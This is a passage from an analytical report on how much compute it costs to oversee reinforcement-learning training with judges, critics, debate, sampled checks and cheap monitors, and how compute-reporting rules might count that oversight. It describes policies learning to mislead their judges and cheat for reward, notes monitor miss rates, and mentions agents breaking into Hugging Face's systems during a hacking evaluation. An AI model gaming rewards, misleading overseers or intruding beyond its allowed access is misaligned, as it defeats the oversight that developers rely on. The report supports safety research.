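When RL grows tenfold, a one-time cost falls to a tenth of its former share, while a per-rollout cost keeps the same share. The per-rollout share rises only if the developer also adds roles, rounds or repeated judgments, which becomes more likely as the policy gets better at misleading its judge. One-time costs can also recur. Constitutional AI's labels and DeepSeek's verifier either needed renewal as the policy changed or would have needed it.

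The methods with the highest overhead are also the ones with measured gains in ability. How much of that overhead is due to safety, rather than to making a better model, depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. In the DeepMind experiment, using the critic's compute for more training with the judge alone would have made the policy worse, so the critic was worth using even for a developer indifferent to safety. If a program can check the answer, however, the same comparison favours the program, which led to higher accuracy without a judge.

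Nearly all the measured gains come from mathematics, code and puzzles, where researchers could check the judge's verdicts against correct answers. Kenton's team thinks the most important open question about debate is whether it extends to tasks without verifiable answers, where it expects persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to detect. Because researchers can't check verdicts in the same way on these tasks, nobody has yet measured how much of the compute for a judge or critic would be worth using on them.

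## How much oversight adds to the total cost

The last section estimated the cost of oversight as a fraction of RL. A developer deciding whether to adopt a scheme also needs to know how much it adds to the cost of the whole model. Let P be the compute for pretraining and Q the compute for post-training, so that the post-training share is s = Q / (P + Q). A scheme that adds a fraction x to post-training costs xQ. As a fraction of the total, that is

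xQ / (P + Q) = s × x.

The table applies this rule to three overheads. A judge that is as large as the policy and writes as much as it reads increases the FLOP of RL with a rule-based reward by about half, so x is about 0.5 if RL makes up nearly all of post-training. An x of 4 is slightly above the higher estimate for DeepSeekMath-V2. The first two rows use DeepSeek's GPU-hours, with V3's context extension counted as part of the base model. The other two use round ratios.

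| Case | Post-training share | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Ratio of 10% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 36% |
| Ratio of 100% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 200% |

A safeguard that doubles the cost of post-training adds 0.18% to the total training cost for V3, and 50% for a model whose pre-training and post-training cost the same. V3's percentage is unusually low because its post-training figure leaves out the RL used to train its teacher model. But even with R1-Zero as the starting point, the percentage added by the same safeguard rises fourteenfold by the time the two stages cost the same.

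RL's share of compute and the overhead of oversight have to be measured in the same unit. In the earlier example, RL accounted for 9% of total FLOP and 20% of total GPU-hours. A judge that adds 50% to RL's FLOP and about 83% to its GPU-hours therefore adds 4.5% to total FLOP but 17% to total GPU-hours. Low utilisation raises both the share and the overhead in GPU-hours, so an outsider who estimates the cost of oversight from FLOP alone could underestimate it by a factor of three or four.

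The overhead, x, also has to be measured as a fraction of all post-training compute. If RL takes 80% of that compute and a judge adds 50% to RL, x is 0.4. If the judge reads only a fifth of the rollouts, x falls to 0.08. The rule leaves out delays as well. People need time to judge examples, and the rounds of a debate have to run one after another, so oversight can delay a training run even when it adds little compute.

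### One-time, sampled and per-rollout checks

Oversight takes more compute as RL grows if it has to process every rollout, but not if it covers a fixed set of examples. Suppose that pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL grows from 1 unit to 10 and then to 100. One developer trains a critic once, using 0.5 units, to help people label a fixed set of examples. Another runs a judge on every rollout, which adds 50% to the compute used for RL. With 1 unit of RL, both methods use 0.5 units. As RL grows, the judge's compute rises to 5 units and then to 50, while the critic's stays at 0.5.

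Judging only a sample of rollouts falls in between. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the policy is cheating in more than one in a thousand rollouts, in a run like Olmo 3's original one, which had 768,000 rollouts over 750 steps. If the policy cheated at that rate, 3,000 randomly chosen rollouts would all be clean with a probability of only 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 clean judgments are fairly good evidence that cheating is rarer than that, provided the judge recognises cheating when it reads it. The sample size needed does not depend on the total number of rollouts.

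The policy changes during training, so the developer draws a new sample every 75 steps. Ten samples require 30,000 judgments, which cover 3.9% of the rollouts. If judging every rollout would add 50% to the cost of RL, judging only the sampled ones adds about 2%.

Now suppose the first tenfold increase in RL compute comes from larger batches and the second from a longer run. The larger batches don't require more judgments, but the longer run has ten times as many steps and so requires ten times as many samples. The table shows each scheme's cost as a fraction of the combined cost of pretraining and RL.

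| Scheme | RL takes 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic trained once | 0.50% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 3,000 rollouts judged every 75 steps | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| Every rollout judged | 0.50% | 4.5% | 25% |

The growth of RL is therefore a problem mainly for oversight that checks every rollout. The last column may underestimate the critic's cost, because the critic's training can go out of date during a long run. Retraining it ten times would bring the cost to 2.5%. Sampling saves nothing extra when RL grows through longer rollouts, because each judgment gets longer in proportion.

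Judging a sample of rollouts is much better for finding a problem than for training it away. Suppose a cheating rollout earns a reward of 1 and an honest failure earns 0. The developer judges a fraction p of rollouts and replaces the reward with a penalty of −F when the judge finds cheating. On average, cheating then earns (1 − p) − pF, which is below zero only if F is greater than (1 − p) / p. With 3.9% of rollouts judged, the penalty has to be about 25 times the reward. Penalties this large and rare would make the updates very noisy. It is probably better to use the sample to find the tasks that allow cheating and then repair them, though the repairs take human or agent time as well as compute.

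Another option is to read everything with a cheap monitor and send only suspicious cases to a better one. Anthropic does this for the agents that work on its own systems, though these are agents in use, not rollouts in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one monitor checks actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system reads what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further analysis, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

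The same design would add very little compute in RL. A monitor one hundredth the policy's size adds 0.25% to the FLOP of an 8NT step if it reads every rollout and returns a score. Sending 0.2% of rollouts to the full-size judge adds another 0.1%. At a post-training share of 50%, the two together add less than 0.2% to total training compute, about as much as doubling post-training would have added for V3.

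The expensive judge reviews only what the cheap monitor flags, so it can't catch what the monitor misses. The miss rate therefore matters more than the coverage, which Anthropic puts at 100% for its agents. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) lists two things outsiders would need to verify such a system: the rate at which it detects known failures, and attacks on it by independent testers.

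### Whether safer training can still compete

When post-training was a tiny share of the total cost, developers could afford almost any safeguard on it, but as that share grows, some schemes that once cost almost nothing become major expenses. If a developer will accept a 5% increase in the total cost of a model, the largest overhead it can accept on post-training is 5% / s, where s is post-training's share of the total. At V3's share, this is 2,800%. At R1-Zero's share, it is about 140%, which is just enough for debate with one critique, by the last section's estimate. The limit falls to 55% when post-training costs a tenth as much as pretraining, and to 10% when the two cost the same. Debate would then add 70% to the total.

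Hubinger's test of training competitiveness asks how much of its lead a developer would lose, and one can convert the added cost into time. In 2025, Epoch AI put the growth of frontier training compute at about fourfold a year. If a developer already uses all the compute it can get, and has to wait for growth to cover the extra cost, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 + s × x) / ln 4.

| Added to the total | Delay |
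|---|---|
| 0.18% | half a day |
| 5% | 2 weeks |
| 25% | 2 months |
| 50% | 3½ months |
| 200% | 9½ months |

A two-month delay would matter in a close race, but a developer with a year's lead could accept it. Many developers would not have to wait at all. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than the largest runs of early 2025, so Anthropic could presumably have spent more money on extra oversight instead of waiting. The formula covers only the wait for chips, though, and a judge that slows down every step also makes the run itself take longer.

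An equal split between the stages may also be the wrong case to plan for. In the chess experiments, the best RL share never exceeded about 28%. At that share, a judge that adds 50% to RL adds 14% to the total, or a little over a month. Oversight adds proportionally more for developers who build on another company's base model, since nearly all of their own compute is post-training.

The overhead also looks smaller when RL already includes a judge, as it did for Kimi K2 and Beam. If a same-size judge writes as much as it reads, the step takes 12NT before any safety check is added. A second judge of the same kind then adds 33% instead of 50%. Putting another question to the existing judge would take far less compute. If the answer is a tenth as long as the rollout, it adds 0.2NT, which is 1.7% of the step, or 0.8% of the total at an equal split between pre-training and post-training.

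Developers do not publish what fraction of their RL uses judges, so it is hard to know how often they could make this saving. Programs still check most answers in mathematics and code. Using the same judge for quality and safety also has a drawback, because a policy that learns to get undeserved high scores for quality may get them for safety too.

A smaller overseer saves more compute. A judge a tenth of the policy's size adds about 5% to an 8NT step, or 2.5% to the total at an equal split. But a small judge is useful only if it can supervise a stronger policy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in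 a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute.

Finding a method this way would be a one-time cost, and a trivial one for a frontier developer. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It shows little more than that a weaker model can supervise well in a small setting with known answers. A developer might also try to make up for a weak judge by having it judge repeatedly. Eight judgments from the small judge add 40% to the cost of the step, almost as much as one judgment from a judge the size of the policy.

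Some oversight benefits developers enough to cover its cost. The critic in the DeepMind debate experiment would do this for a developer without access to correct answers. Checks for cheating on coding tasks work similarly, because customers do not want a model that passes tests without solving the problem. Competition gives developers a reason to keep these checks.

Competitive pressure is strongest against checks for behaviour that customers would not notice. For instance, having Beam's judge read whole rollouts instead of only the final patches would have cost more and might not have improved the product. For this kind of check, all of s × x is a cost of safety. The claim that the shift makes oversight uncompetitive therefore has some force for thorough checks on every rollout when those checks bring no commercial benefit, but it is too broad as a claim about oversight in general.

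### Counting compute that serves both purposes

For a check that improves both safety and ability, the added compute also depends on the baseline. DeepSeekMath-V2 is an extreme case, using an estimated 8NT per proof for the generator alone and up to 38NT for the full scheme. Suppose the generator's own RL and pretraining each take 100 units of compute.

- If everything beyond the generator counts as oversight, the scheme adds 375 units to 200, or 188%.
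- If the developer would have built the verifier and rewarded honest self-assessment anyway, the baseline is 500 units. Only the meta-verifier remains, and its 75 units add 15%.
- If the meta-verifier counts as part of the mathematics project too, because the automatic labels depend on it, the cost of oversight is zero.

The training is identical in all three cases. A percentage for "oversight" therefore means little unless the developer states what it is comparing with.

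Regulators would face the same problem if they limited the compute that companies use to improve AI. Several proposals of this kind appeared in November 2026, after some developers called for slowing, or "pacing", frontier AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

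*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week after Lifland's post, describes how this could work. A company would log the GPU-hours of every workload, along with details such as who ran it and on what data. It would then sort the workloads into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Any workload that improves capabilities would count as "capabilities", even if it also helps with safety. This includes training more capable models, generating data for them, and running models internally to support either.

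Under this definition, a judge whose scores enter the reward would almost certainly count as capabilities compute, as would DeepSeek's verifier and probably its meta-verifier. A monitor that reads rollouts and only alerts the staff more plausibly counts as safety compute. But if the staff use its alerts to repair flawed tasks, the monitor also improves the capabilities of the next model. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that there are many such edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as no company can use "non-capabilities" compute in a way that greatly improves its models.

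In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) reach a similar view. They want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition, and they want restrictions on the activities it covers to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to get around them. The simplest definition that meets these conditions would cover everything an AI company does, but they want a narrower one, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the limit. They also consider activities that use little compute negligible, which would exempt most one-time critics and small samples, but not a judge run on every rollout.

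That caution makes sense for slowing AI progress, but it affects how much training a company gives up for oversight. Suppose a limit allows a company 100 units of capabilities compute, all of which it uses for RL, and a judge would add 50% to the compute for RL. If the judge counts toward the limit, the company can do only 67 units of RL, because the judge uses the other 33. If it doesn't count, the company can do 100 units of RL and take 50 for the judge from elsewhere. Each rollout takes the same compute either way, but counting the judge makes the company give up a third of its RL, which is a strong reason to leave the judge out.

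In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, pacing cuts capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while misuse classifiers and non-capabilities research each rise from 4% to 11%. Such a company would have plenty of compute for monitoring that counts as safety, but checks built into the reward would compete with capabilities work for the reduced share. Regulators who want both kinds of oversight might have to exempt a judge's compute explicitly, and then watch for companies that pass off ordinary reward models as safety judges.

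Verified reports could also weaken the competitive argument against oversight. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) point out that pacing can work by reducing the inputs to AI development or by requiring safeguards that make developers use those inputs less efficiently. A judge on every rollout is such a safeguard. If every leading developer has to run one and can verify that its rivals do too, none falls behind the others by paying for it.

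The totals in such reports may be too coarse for that purpose. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat, but overseeing a final training run may add less than 6% to a company's research budget, as the next calculation shows. Auditors would do better to look at the logs, since the proposal has companies record which workload each monitor covers.

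### The company's whole research budget

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Companies also pay for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the final runs' share of this spending for three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from the companies' stock market listing documents and compared it with the estimated training cost of models released about a quarter later. The last column below gives the cost of an oversight scheme that makes the final runs 25% more expensive, as a judge with x = 0.5 does when the two stages cost the same.

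| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share | Scheme's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 2.4%, or $120 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 5.7%, or $8 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 3.1%, or $7 million |

MiniMax's figure is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, although this is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. All three shares are based on dollars. The final runs' share would probably be higher if measured in FLOP, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

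The OpenAI row also combines figures from different periods. Its budget is from 2024, when post-training was probably still a small part of most final runs, so the same judge would have added much less than 25%. If RL made later final runs a larger part of the budget, the true figure for those years could be above 2.4%.

A safeguard that adds a quarter to the cost of a model's final training run may add only a few percent to the total cost of developing the model, but only if the developer can leave the safeguard out of its experiments. That seems doubtful, because settings that work best without a judge may not work best with one, as the lower learning rate in Kenton and colleagues' debate training suggests. If a third of OpenAI's other research spending went to RL experiments, and each experiment needed the same judge, the safeguard would add another 15% to development costs, for a total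 of about 17%. If every experiment had the same mix of pretraining and RL as the final run, the safeguard would add the full 25%.

Safety is another reason to monitor experiments. According to PyTorchKR, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Oversight limited to the final training run would not have covered that evaluation.

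*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. This suggests that with a fixed budget and the same researchers, an overhead of 2.4% would slow a company's progress by about 1%, and an overhead of 25% would slow it by nearly 10%, because less compute would be left for everything else. The exponents are assumptions, but the slowdown will be smaller than the overhead in any model where compute and labour both matter. Oversight that takes up researchers' time would also reduce the labour available for research.

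Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If Anthropic's final runs had the same share of its compute budget as OpenAI's did in 2024, a scheme that used 2.4% of the budget would equal 40% of the compute that went to safety. That is a small share of the company's compute, but it could look very large to a safety team that had to supply it from its own allocation.

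The 6% figure does not measure how much Anthropic spends on overseeing training. A judge inside an RL run could count as safety work or as ordinary training, and PyTorchKR notes that outsiders would need the category definitions to check the figure. They would also need to rerun the classification on a random sample of workloads. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that the percentage does not reflect its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. The figure also covers a single week, which may be unrepresentative. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.
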